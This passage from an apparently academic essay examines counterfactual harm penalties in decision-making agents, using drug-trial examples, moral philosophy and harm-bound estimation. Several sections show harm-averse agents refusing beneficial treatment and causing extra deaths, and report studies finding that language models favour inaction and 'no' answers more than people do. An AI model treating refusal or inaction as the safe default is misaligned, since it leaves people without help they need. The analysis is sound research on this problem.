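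These possibilities suggest that someone who does not benefit from a low harm figure should set the default before the agent acts, and that the agent should not be able to change it. A professional body or regulator could set it for medicine, while Alice can reasonably set it for her own investments. Courts have baselines for awarding damages, but they apply them after the event, and an agent needs one before it acts.

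Richens and colleagues call the freedom to choose the default "a feature rather than a fault", and Beckers and colleagues say much the same of their default utility. I think this is right for describing harm. A researcher can report a drug's harm compared with no treatment and with the standard drug, and readers can use whichever figure they need. This freedom also helps people find out what they disagree about.

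An agent, however, has to act on one figure. In the variant where treatment 2 saves 90% of patients, an agent with λ = 1.5 gives treatment 2 if the default is no treatment, because treatment 2 scores 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.825 and treatment 1 scores 0.8. If the default is treatment 1, treatment 2 scores 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.78, so the agent gives treatment 1, and ten more patients in every hundred die. The default makes no difference to an agent with λ = 0, but the more weight an agent gives to harm, the more its decisions can depend on the default, and neither definition explains how to choose it.

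## Why harm-averse agents favour inaction

Raising λ always helps the default action, because the default never causes counterfactual harm. Suppose that an agent takes the default a₀ and outcome y follows. Then Y₀, the outcome under the default, is the outcome that occurred, so

P(Y₀ = y | a₀, x, y) = 1

h(a₀, x, y) = max{0, U(a₀, x, y) − U(a₀, x, y)} = 0

The proof holds only if the default is a definite action in each context. Suppose the default is a coin toss between the two drugs, and the agent tosses its own coin. The two tosses differ half the time, and each drug harms 16 patients in 100 relative to the other, so the agent's expected harm is 0.08 even though it follows the default policy.

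When the default is no treatment, an agent refuses treatment 2 once λ exceeds 3, because the treatment's score of 0.8 − 0.1λ then falls below the 0.5 for doing nothing. If no other drug is available, 30 more patients in every 100 die than if the agent had used treatment 2.

The threshold depends on how common the allergy is. The agent treats patients only if treatment saves at least 1 + λ lives for each patient it kills who would otherwise have lived. If a share q of patients is allergic, the agent therefore refuses to treat once λ exceeds 1/q − 2.

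| Allergic patients | Saved, per 100 | Killed who would have lived, per 100 | Agent refuses if λ is above | Extra deaths from refusing, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 10% | 45 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 98 | 49 |

The last row matters because Richens and colleagues used λ = 100 for aripiprazole, on the grounds that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. Suppose that 200 people have the disease and 1% of patients are allergic. Treatment 2 would save 99 of them and kill one who would have lived. An agent with λ = 100 would choose Treatment 2 only if it saved more than 101 people for each one it killed, so the agent withholds it and 100 people die instead of two.

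The same arithmetic gives users some protection. Since the default's score always equals its expected utility, an agent with a positive λ never chooses an action that it expects to leave the user worse off on average than the default would. It also has no reason to do nothing when a harmless treatment is available, so it gives treatment 1 at any λ, though few real treatments are harmless for every patient.

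Changing the default answers the objection by Beckers and colleagues that a hospital harms nobody by treating nobody. If the default is treatment 2, as the standard of care, withholding it scores 0.5 − 0.4λ, so every harm-averse agent gives the drug. But agents are then biased towards standard practice instead of inaction.

Beckers and colleagues sometimes accept a result that favours inaction. In one of their examples, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They assume a default in which everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms no one. This conclusion holds only if the default includes the five patients' deaths. If the default is their present health, death leaves them worse off than the default, so by the definition the hospital harms them by not operating. Still, most people share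 the verdict about Billy, which suggests that treating harm and benefit asymmetrically may sometimes be right.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many moral philosophers hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if there is no moral difference between the two, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and disease should cause an outcry.

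Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, discusses the main proposals. For Philippa Foot, someone who starts or sustains the sequence of events leading to a harm does the harm, while someone who lets an existing sequence run its course allows it. Warren Quinn distinguishes harm that comes from an agent's action from harm that comes from her inaction. On Woollard's own account, an agent does harm only if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects her behaviour to it. A fact is usually substantial if it is about what is the case rather than what is not the case.

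Quinn defended the doctrine by arguing that a morality without constraints would leave out the fact that a person's body belongs to that person. This is a good reason to have some constraints, but critics reply that it doesn't explain why they should be on doing harm in particular.

The best-known argument against the doctrine uses a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, although he only allowed the death. Defenders answer that the distinction can matter in other cases even if it doesn't here, where both men have the same murderous motive. That is a fair answer, but defenders still have to explain when the distinction matters.

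Even if the doctrine is true, it differs from λ, as shown by a case of Foot's that MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, call Rescue. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and a walker blocks the only path that gets you there in time. Most people think you must not run the walker over. Shelly Kagan pointed out that the doctrine can't fully explain this, because driving on would also actively benefit the five. The explanation also needs the principle that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for benefiting. This principle is much closer to λ. If stopping is the default, driving on has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so an agent with λ above 4 stops.

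But λ penalises departures from a default, whether or not the agent acts. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you seem to do harm and not merely allow it, yet your counterfactual harm is zero if staying still is the default. Conversely, a doctor who withholds a standard drug only allows her patient to die, but λ penalises her if standard care is the default.

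The two also differ when the loss would have happened anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale if he refuses. Under the doctrine, the sale is wrong because it does harm, but its counterfactual harm is zero, so harm aversion would not deter him at any value of λ.

λ does not account for whether the person at risk is also the one who benefits. In the rescue example, the walker would gain nothing from her own death. In the two-treatment example, a patient who takes treatment 2 gets both the risk and the benefit, and her chance of dying falls from 50% to 20%. If she cares only about surviving, she would ask for the drug. An agent that refuses her because its λ is 4 overrides her preferences in order to protect her, and here the asymmetry between harm and benefit is a defect. The asymmetry is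 easier to defend when one person bears the risk and someone else benefits.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an asymmetry between harm and benefit leads to absurd results once we count distant effects. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child comes to exist. That child will affect other people's lives and who is born in the next generation. Over the centuries, some people will die in accidents that would not have happened without your trip, and others will avoid accidents that would have happened without it.

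A trip to buy groceries affects the future, causing some deaths and preventing others, and you have no reason to expect more of one than of the other. But if deaths you cause count for more than deaths you prevent, these effects weigh against the trip, and they matter far more than your groceries. Staying at home affects the future too, but you would merely allow those effects. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as a reason to doubt the usual constraints on doing harm.

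The same argument applies to a harm-averse agent whose default is to do nothing. If an action causes N deaths and prevents N others, its effect on expected utility is zero and its penalty is λN. However small λ is, the penalty outweighs any everyday benefit once N is large enough.

N depends on how the causal model pairs outcomes, as did the harm in the aripiprazole model. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying in a road accident whether or not you drive. If the same people would die either way, you harm nobody. If your trip completely changes who dies, about ten people die who would have lived, and about ten live who would have died. MacAskill and Mogensen give good reasons to expect such a change over the long run. The agent that Richens and colleagues describe avoids paralysis because it counts only its user's utility, but an agent that counted harm to everyone would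 be paralysed.

James Lenman replies that consequences nobody could foresee are morally irrelevant. A programmer might implement this by ignoring any effect whose probability falls below a cut-off. MacAskill and Mogensen object that you could then press a button with a chance just below the cut-off of killing one person, and would have no reason to reconsider on learning that it had the same chance of killing a million. Ignoring effects that pass through long and obscure causal chains is no better. In their example, pressing a button starts a machine with millions of hidden parts that ends up killing someone, and whoever pressed the button has killed her despite the machine's complexity.

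Another reply is that, on the counterfactual account, you don't harm people who exist only because of your trip, since they cannot be worse off because of it. But those people will affect others who would have existed anyway, and MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before people who would have existed anyway stopped being born.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that constraints might cover only harms we intend or use as a means. This would permit a driver to go to the supermarket, since she intends no accidents. But the driver in Rescue doesn't use the walker's death as a means either, so the constraint would not forbid his action. An agent that followed it would also have no objection to treatment 2, since nobody intends the allergic reaction.

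In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) proposes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises nobody's risk of suffering harm. A trip to the supermarket meets this condition because it is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill her. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar idea, using the example of an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that would save more patients on board. Such an ambulance might make everyone in town safer, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

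For a designer, Unruh's proposal comes close to replacing counterfactual harm with interventionist harm. It would let the agent give treatment 2 when there is no other drug, because treatment 2 lowers every patient's risk of death. But like interventionist harm, it would give the agent no reason to prefer treatment 1. Anyone who keeps the original intuition about the two drugs therefore needs a different answer to the paralysis argument.

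MacAskill and Mogensen propose that we avoid paralysis by devoting our lives to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected good is large enough to compete with the distant harms. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this doesn't work, because a longer future also contains more harms for which we would be responsible. It adds that an asymmetry strong enough to forbid driving would also forbid having children, which few of its defenders accept.

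The forum reply also identifies a weak point in the argument, namely how strong the asymmetry has to be. If an action's distant effects bring r units of benefit for each unit of harm, an agent objects to them only when 1 + λ is greater than r. If most lives contain much more good than bad, r may be well above 1, and a moderate λ would not make the agent object. But this applies only if we count the good in the lives of people who would not otherwise have existed, which requires assigning a utility to non-existence. For the road deaths alone, r is 1, so the agent objects for any positive λ.

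### Omission bias in people and language models

In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less dangerous than the flu. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias.

We can translate such answers into values of λ. Suppose a parent refuses the vaccine unless it kills fewer than 5 children in 10,000. She wants at least two deaths prevented for each one caused, so she acts like an agent with λ = 1. No finite λ matches a parent who refuses any risk at all. As with treatment 2, the child who takes the risk is also the one who benefits, so it seems fair to call the refusal a bias. The same preference would be harder to dismiss as a bias in Rescue.

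*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested language models for the same tendency. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than the participants'. A preregistered study with 490 people replicated this result and found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. In more naturalistic dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both the omission bias and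 the bias towards "no", while the human participants showed neither.

The models' preference for the word "no" makes it harder to read their answers as considered judgements, because it could not reflect a moral view in the way a preference for inaction could. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The studies tested advice on dilemmas rather than agents with a harm penalty, but they matter to a designer who plans to learn a utility function from a language model's judgements.

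Suppose the learned utility function assigns −0.5 to a death from treatment 2 and 0 to a death from the disease. The expected utility of treatment 2 then falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Its expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because each death now counts as a larger loss, including a loss of 0.5 for patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. The agent now refuses treatment 2 once λ passes 1 instead of 3, because the designer has, perhaps without noticing, penalised the same deaths twice.

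### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a smaller λ. With any value between 0 and 3, the agent gives treatment 2 to patients who have no alternative, and still favours treatment 1 when both drugs are available. But a small λ gives weak protection against harm. With λ = 0.1, the agent switches from treatment 1 to treatment 2 once treatment 2 saves about 81% of patients instead of 80%. At that point treatment 2 saves one more patient in 100 overall than treatment 1, but kills more than nine who would have lived untreated.

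A designer could instead add a penalty for withholding benefits. Let μ be the extra weight on a benefit that the agent fails to provide. Where the choice is between treatment 2 and nothing, doing nothing then scores 0.5 − 0.4μ, and the agent treats if

0.4 × (1 + μ) > 0.1 × (1 + λ)

Only the ratio of 1 + λ to 1 + μ matters, so this has the same effect as lowering λ. If the two penalties are equal, they cancel and the agent maximises expected utility. With more than two options, the designer must also decide which possible benefits the agent was supposed to provide.

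Making standard care the default leaves λ unchanged, but it can stop an agent from adopting a better treatment. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard and a new drug saves 90% of patients, whether or not they are allergic to treatment 2. Out of every 100 patients, the new drug saves 18 who would have died on treatment 2 and kills 8 who would have survived on it. An agent with λ above 1.25 keeps prescribing treatment 2, and ten more patients in 100 die than would on the new drug. If the default is instead no treatment, and the new drug kills 5 patients in 100 who would have lived untreated, even an agent with λ = 4 would choose the new drug. It scores 0.9 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing and 0.4 for treatment 2.

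An agent can cap expected harm instead of weighting it by λ, and maximise expected utility among the options within the cap. This prevents weighted harm from outweighing large benefits, but it forbids an option just over the cap however many people that option would save. The default is within any cap, so the bias towards inaction remains whenever the cap is tight. With a cap of 0.1 or more, both drugs are allowed and the agent has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

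If the cap applies to the average harm across patients, it can also lead to rationing. Suppose treatment 2 is the only drug and the cap is 0.05. The agent can't treat everyone without exceeding the cap, but it can treat half of the patients, chosen at random. Out of every 100 patients, 65 then survive, compared with 80 if all of them had taken the drug.

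## Estimating harm that no experiment can observe

A hospital with only trial results cannot calculate either treatment's harm rate, but it can calculate a range that must contain that rate. An agent with a harm penalty needs the harm rate to choose, although interventionists think that nobody needs it.

### The limits that a trial sets

Let p₀ be the share of patients who recover untreated and p₁ the share who recover with treatment. The harm rate h is the share who would recover untreated but die with treatment.

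Every harmed patient belongs both to the group who recover untreated and to the group who die when treated, so h cannot exceed the size of the smaller group. There is also a minimum. If fewer patients recover with the treatment than without it, then at least p₀ − p₁ of those who would recover untreated must die when treated. Together,

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

Statisticians call limits of this kind Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Both treatments have p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.8, so both get the interval from 0 to 0.2. As the tables of patients showed, every value in that interval is consistent with the trial results. A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would not narrow the interval.

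Testing both drugs in one trial doesn't help to rank them by harm. There are eight types of patient, according to whether they live or die under each of the three options, but the trial measures only three survival rates. The harm of each treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, whatever the harm of the other. The trial therefore can't rule out that treatment 1 is the one that kills patients who would have lived.

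### Sorting patients by what doctors can measure

Covariates, which are features that doctors can measure before treatment, narrow the interval. Suppose a blood test sorts patients into two groups of equal size. In one group 90% are robust, and in the other 10% are. The test says nothing about resistance to treatment 1 or allergy to treatment 2. A trial would then find these survival rates:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
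|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly robust | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Mostly frail | 10% | 64% | 80% |

We calculate the limits for each group and then average them. Treatment 1 harms between 0 and 4% of the mostly robust group and between 0 and 10% of the mostly frail group, so its interval is now 0 to 7%. Treatment 2 harms between 10% and 20% of the mostly robust group and between 0 and 10% of the mostly frail group, so its interval is 5% to 15%.

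The trial now proves that treatment 2 kills at least five patients in 100 who would have lived. It still doesn't prove that treatment 2 does more harm than treatment 1, because the intervals for the two treatments overlap. The test would have to be right about robustness for about 92% of patients before the intervals separated. A perfect test would give a harm of exactly 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

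In *What's the Harm?*, Nathan Kallus proves that a trial determines the harm only if, for almost every type of patient that doctors can distinguish, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. A perfect test for robustness meets this condition because it identifies who would live untreated.

The minimum rises above zero only if the treatment lowers the average survival rate of some group. Here, all the proven harm comes from the mostly robust patients, whose survival rate falls from 90% to 80%. Once doctors see this, they can stop giving treatment 2 to that group. Kallus shows that if each group gets the option that is better for it on average, the data can never prove that anyone would have done better with the other option. The data cannot rule it out either. If treatment 2 were the only drug, up to ten patients in 100 might still have done better with the other option.

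Patients in a real trial have many features, and a statistician has to estimate the survival rates for each combination. The obvious method is to fit a model of those rates, calculate the limits for each patient and average them, but any error in the fitted rates then carries over into the limits. Kallus instead divides the patients into several groups and fits the models with one group left out at a time. He then corrects the predictions for that group using the patients' actual outcomes and the probability that each patient would get the treatment she got. In a randomised trial the statistician knows that probability, so poor predictions do not bias the result.

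The models may also be wrong about which patients the treatment makes worse off on average. This widens the interval but leaves it valid. For any group of patients, the fall in the group's survival rate multiplied by its share of the population is a lower bound on the harm. The best lower bound comes from the group made up of exactly those patients for whom the average effect is negative, so choosing a different group by mistake can only lower the bound. Similarly, each type of patient has two upper bounds, and choosing the wrong one can only raise the upper limit of the interval.

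Kallus tried the method on a French experiment with job-seekers, who received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would raise employment slightly on average. The minimum harm from that move was zero when calculated without covariates, but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. This means that some people who stayed unemployed under the public programme would have found work under the private one. The covariates were only somewhat informative, and the method cannot identify which individuals would be harmed.

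Using covariates from a randomised trial requires no assumption about how a patient's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. With data from ordinary practice, the statistician must assume that the measured features account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

### Learning from patients' own choices

Mueller and Pearl's example of a hypothetical drug shows how much a second source of data can add to a trial. In the trial, 49% of treated men and 21% of untreated men survive, which implies only that the drug harms between 0 and 21% of men. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of those men survive. Combining the two sources shows that the drug harms exactly 21% of men.

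1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% of all men survive when treated, so no man who refuses the drug would survive it.
2. Of the 30% who refuse, 70% survive, which is 21% of all men.
3. Those 21% live without the drug and would die with it. The harm is therefore exactly 21%, the most that the trial allowed.

Like the blood test, a man's own choice narrows the interval. It does so only because the men who refuse the drug differ greatly from those who take it. If their choices were unrelated to how they would fare, the interval would stay at 0 to 21%.

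The method also assumes that both sets of data describe the same population, and that taking part in a trial does not change anyone's outcome. Small mismatches matter because the calculation subtracts one rate from another. If the trial had enrolled slightly healthier men and 52% had survived the drug, the harm would appear to lie between 18% and 21%. If 48% had survived, step 1 would give −1% as the share of men who refuse the drug and would survive it. The statistician could see that a negative share is impossible, but would have no such sign of error in the first case.

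### Assuming more about the treatment

A common assumption in causal inference is monotonicity, which means that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. It helps in estimating benefit, because the benefit rate then equals the average effect, which is 0.3 for both treatments. But it can't be used to estimate harm, because it assumes that the harm is zero. In the running example, monotonicity holds for treatment 1 but not for treatment 2, and the overall survival rates don't reveal this difference. Grouping patients by their blood test results can reveal it, because under monotonicity the treatment can't lower survival in any group.

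A weaker assumption, based on medical knowledge, can set a ceiling on harm. If doctors are sure that a drug cannot make the disease itself worse, only deaths from other causes can count as harm. Treatment 1 then has a ceiling of zero, because everyone who dies on it dies of the disease. Treatment 2 keeps its ceiling of 0.2.

A fully specified causal model replaces the interval with a single number, but where that number falls in the interval depends on assumptions that the trial cannot test. Richens and colleagues prove that for any survival rates found in a trial, there is a causal model that fits them and makes each patient's outcomes under different actions independent. Assuming independence gives both drugs a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which attributes ten deaths per 100 to treatment 1 that it did not cause, even though independence may look like a neutral choice when nothing is known.

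| Added to the trial | Treatment 1, harmed per 100 | Treatment 2, harmed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| Blood test that is right for 90% | 0 to 7 | 5 to 15 |
| Perfect test for robustness | 0 | 10 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 0 |
| Independent outcomes | 10 | 10 |
| The true causal model | 0 | 10 |

### Outcomes with many levels

With two outcomes, the only way to be harmed is to die instead of living. A scale with more levels has more ways. Suppose patients are spread evenly over a scale and the treatment does not change the spread. With two levels, at most half of them can be worse off. With ten levels, the treatment might move every patient down one level, except for those at the bottom, whom it moves to the top. The trial would show no change, although 90% of patients were worse off. With 100 levels, the figure could be 99%.

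*What's the Harm?* gives the limits for such outcomes. To find the minimum, we pick a cut-off on the scale and count how many more patients fall below it with treatment than without. Treatment must have moved at least that many patients down the scale. The best minimum comes from the cut-off where this difference is largest. That cut-off may vary between types of patient, so we also have to estimate it for each type.

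Counterfactual harm can be informative when the outcome has more than two levels, although Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it tends not to be. In their own tuberculosis example, the trial of strong antibiotics against no treatment implies that between a half and two thirds of patients benefit. Nobody can have the same outcome under both options, so the rest, between a third and a half, are harmed. The interval is fairly narrow because each option leads to only two of the six outcomes.

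The problem is also smaller for an agent that weighs losses by their size. In the ten-level case, 90% of patients may be worse off, but by only one level each. The largest average loss consistent with the trial is 2.5 levels, which is 28% of the distance from the bottom level to the top, compared with 50% when there are only two levels. Adding levels therefore widens the range for the number of people harmed much more than the range for how much they lose.

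### Choosing when the harm is uncertain

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent penalise the largest harm that the data allow, which it must first calculate. When there are few options, a program can do this by listing every type of patient and searching for the mix that fits the trial and contains the most harm. The number of types doubles with each added option, so three options (two drugs or no treatment) give eight types and ten options give 1,024. A diagram of which variables influence which others helps, even without the equations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* cites Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) for systematic ways to calculate limits from such a diagram.

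The agent still has to turn an interval into a decision. It could assume the worst case, use the midpoint, or minimise its greatest possible regret. Regret is the gap between the chosen option's score and the best option's score under the true causal model. Given only the trial data, all three rules rank the two drugs equally, but they differ on when the agent should choose neither drug.

| Rule | One drug available: agent refuses if λ is above | Both drugs available: agent refuses if λ is above |
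|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 3 |
| Least possible regret | 3 | 1.5 |

An agent that assumes the worst case never underestimates the harm. But once λ passes 1.5, it withholds treatment 1, even though that treatment harms nobody, and 30 more patients in 100 die. When doing nothing is the default, its harm is certain to be zero, so under this rule every gap in the agent's knowledge counts against acting.

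Strangely, an agent that minimizes its maximum regret may give a drug when it is the only one available but refuse to treat anyone when a second drug is added. Take λ = 2 and suppose there is one drug. If the drug is as harmful as the trial allows, treating scores 0.4 and doing nothing scores 0.5, so treating has a regret of 0.1. If the drug is harmless, doing nothing has a regret of 0.3. Treating has the lower maximum regret, so the agent treats. Now add the second drug, with the same trial results. The agent might pick the harmful drug when the other is harmless, which raises the maximum regret of treating to 0.4. Doing nothing still has a maximum regret of 0.3, so the agent now treats nobody.

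The midpoint avoids this and is easy to compute, but the data don't make the middle of the interval more likely than the ends. Here, the midpoint happens to give the same answer as assuming the outcomes are independent.

Better information helps more than a better decision rule. If every patient must get the same drug, the blood test gives all three rules enough information to rank treatment 1 above treatment 2, even though the intervals overlap. But a doctor with that test could instead give treatment 1 to the mostly robust patients and treatment 2 to the mostly frail ones, which would raise survival from 80% to 88%. She would need only the average survival rates to see this.

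### How harmful an AI believes its decision to be

An overseer may want to know whether an AI system expects its own decision to do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an outsider could infer this from the system's decisions and their results. The paper assumes the system behaves as if guided by a causal model of the world. In the paper, a system is "grounded" if that model correctly predicts the results of each available decision, as it might after extensive training in the same environment.

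Grounding fixes what the system believes about survival rates but not how it pairs each patient's possible outcomes, so its belief about harm has the same limits as an estimate from a trial. A grounded system that prescribes treatment 2 might believe that the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills 20 such patients in 100.

With survival rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the formula printed in the paper instead gives a perceived harm between 0.3 and 0.5. This is a mistake, because the formula bounds the probability that the patient would live under both decisions. The paper's definition of harm requires that she live under the default and die under the decision taken, which has a probability between 0 and 0.2.

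An overseer can still learn something from the corrected limits. If a grounded system sees the blood test and prescribes treatment 2 to a mostly robust patient, it must believe there is at least a 10% chance that the drug will kill her when she would have lived without it. By contrast, observed behaviour does not narrow the range of possible values for the system's belief in its own fairness, which the paper defines by how the same person would have fared as a member of another group.

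These results depend on grounding, and the paper considers what happens if it holds only roughly. If the system's beliefs about survival could be wrong by up to five percentage points for each option, the limits on perceived harm from treatment 2 widen from 0–0.2 to 0–0.25. The problem is worse if the system has learned to value something other than survival. Unless the overseer knows how that goal relates to survival, they can learn little about what the system would count as a harm by observing whether patients survive.

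### Whether there is a fact to estimate

All these methods assume that each patient has a definite outcome without treatment, even if we cannot observe it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if the laws of physics are chancy, the counterfactual comparative account makes nearly every harm indeterminate.

The argument starts from the standard philosophical view of counterfactuals. "If I had let go of this ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the nearest possible worlds where I let go. These worlds share our history up to about that moment and obey our physical laws. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, those laws allow a tiny chance that the ball stays in the air. On those interpretations, the ball stays in the air in some of the nearest worlds, so the statement is false.

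Suppose a woman dies at 20. In three of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6 units to her. In a fourth, a quantum fluctuation damages the pain centre of her brain, and the rest of her life is worth −10. It is then indeterminate whether her death harms her by 2, 4 or 6 units or benefits her by 10. Pitcovski and Peet think that almost any event has a freak alternative like this, so that hardly anything is determinately harmful.

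Deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics do not solve this problem. Pitcovski and Peet point out that a chancy world is at least possible, and that a theory of harm should not imply that a genocide in such a world did its victims no determinate harm.

They consider several ways to exclude worlds with freak events. We could say that one world is the nearest as a brute fact. But we could never know which, so for all we know the nearest alternative to a famine was even worse for its victims. We could count only what happens in most of the nearest worlds, or treat worlds with freak events as more distant. We could instead accept the indeterminacy and say that "her death harmed her" is true to a high degree.

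These replies give implausible results when the freak event actually happens. Suppose a man's life will have a total value of −100 unless a certain process raises it to 150. The process begins, but an event E stops it. E also makes possible a wildly improbable quantum event, which happens and brings the total to 200, so E has benefited him by 50. If E had not occurred, his total would have been 150. In the worlds with E that are nearest to that one, the quantum event does not happen and his total is −100. The absence of E would therefore have benefited him by 250, even though E actually left him better off. Less extreme freak events do occur. In December 2020, South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 people had picked those numbers.

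Pitcovski and Peet tentatively conclude that we should reject the comparative account, but they concede that no other account explains as well why death is a harm.

The formula for counterfactual harm suggests a reply that they do not consider, because it averages over the possible outcomes by probability and does not require them all to agree. If the three ordinary futures are equally likely and the painful one has a one-in-a-billion chance, the young woman's death has an expected harm of about 4 and an expected benefit of about a hundred-millionth. This leaves no indeterminacy that matters to a decision. An agent choosing beforehand also avoids the puzzle about E, because it compares both options from the same starting point, before any miracle has happened.

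A structural causal model removes the puzzle afterwards as well. It would treat the quantum event as a background factor. Without E, the man's total is 150. If E is restored with the same background factors, the quantum event happens again and his total returns to 200. The gain from E and the loss from its absence are both 50. But this relies on the assumption that how the quantum event would turn out if E occurred is already determined, which is false in a truly chancy world.

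How much this matters depends on when the outcome is settled. If patients are already robust or allergic before the doctor acts, the outcome depends little on chance, and it makes sense to ask who would have lived. Suppose instead that nothing about a patient determines whether she would survive untreated. She has a 50% chance, and each drug raises it to 80%. If we compare her chances, neither drug harms her. If we treat her survival under each option as an independent draw, each drug has a harm of 0.1. On either calculation, treatment 2 is no more harmful than treatment 1.

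## Limiting harm in treatment recommendation and decision support

Trial data usually give only a range for the harm rate, so a decision rule meant to limit harm has to account for that range. Researchers have designed such rules for choosing treatments, for systems that advise experts, and for agents that treat the same patient repeatedly.

### Weighting harm in a treatment policy

A treatment policy is a rule that uses a patient's features to decide whether to treat her. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, learn such a policy from past patients' features, treatments and outcomes. The designer sets a gain g for treating a patient whom the treatment saves, a loss l for treating one whom it kills, and a cost c for treating anyone. For patients with features x, the average value of treating them is

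g × τ(x) − (l − g) × h(x) − c

where τ is the average effect of the treatment and h is the harm rate. If g = 1, l = 1 + λ and c = 0, this is τ − λh, the change in harm-penalised utility.

The data determine τ but give only a range for the harm rate h. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore pick a comparison policy and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to it, across all harm rates within their ranges. The comparison policy can be to treat nobody, treat everybody, or follow an "oracle" that knows the true harm rates.

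The choice of comparison can matter more than λ. If the comparison is to treat nobody, the worst case is that harm is at its upper limit U(x), so the agent treats only if τ(x) is at least λU(x). If the comparison is to treat everybody, the worst case for withholding treatment is that harm is at its lower limit, which is zero for any group that the treatment helps on average. The agent then treats every such group, so even with λ set to 100 it makes the same decisions as an agent that ignores harm. The oracle comparison falls between the two.

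Suppose treatment 2 is the only drug, λ is 2 and the baseline is no treatment. With only the overall trial results, the agent withholds the drug and 50% of patients survive. With the blood test, which correctly classifies 90% of patients as robust or frail, it treats only the mostly frail group and 85% of all patients survive, five percentage points more than if everyone had taken the drug.

Once the worst case replaces the unknown harm rate, the objective contains only survival rates with and without treatment, weighted according to the patient's features. A trial can measure these rates, even though the agent's original utility is counterfactual.

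To find the weights, the agent first trains classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about each type of patient, such as whether treatment raises the chance of survival. It then fits the policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the utility lost because of limited data depends on how well these classifiers perform.

Their main theorem covers only policies that treat all patients with the same features alike, but randomising treatment can reduce the maximum regret. With one drug, λ = 2 and only the overall trial results, treating a random three quarters of patients instead of all of them lowers the maximum regret from 0.1 to 0.075. If the drug is treatment 1, this also lowers the share of patients who survive from 80% to 72.5%.

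Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, for patients with possible pulmonary hypertension. They varied how much more weight the method gave to causing a death than to failing to prevent one. The resulting rules differed substantially with this weight and with the comparison policy. They also found a trade-off between limiting the worst-case share of patients harmed and limiting the worst-case share whom the policy fails to save. A hospital would have to choose both the weight and the comparison policy before using the method to decide who should have the procedure.

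### Capping the share of patients harmed

A designer can instead limit how many people the policy harms. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximises the average outcome treats everyone in the group. The paper's method keeps the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed below a chosen level α.

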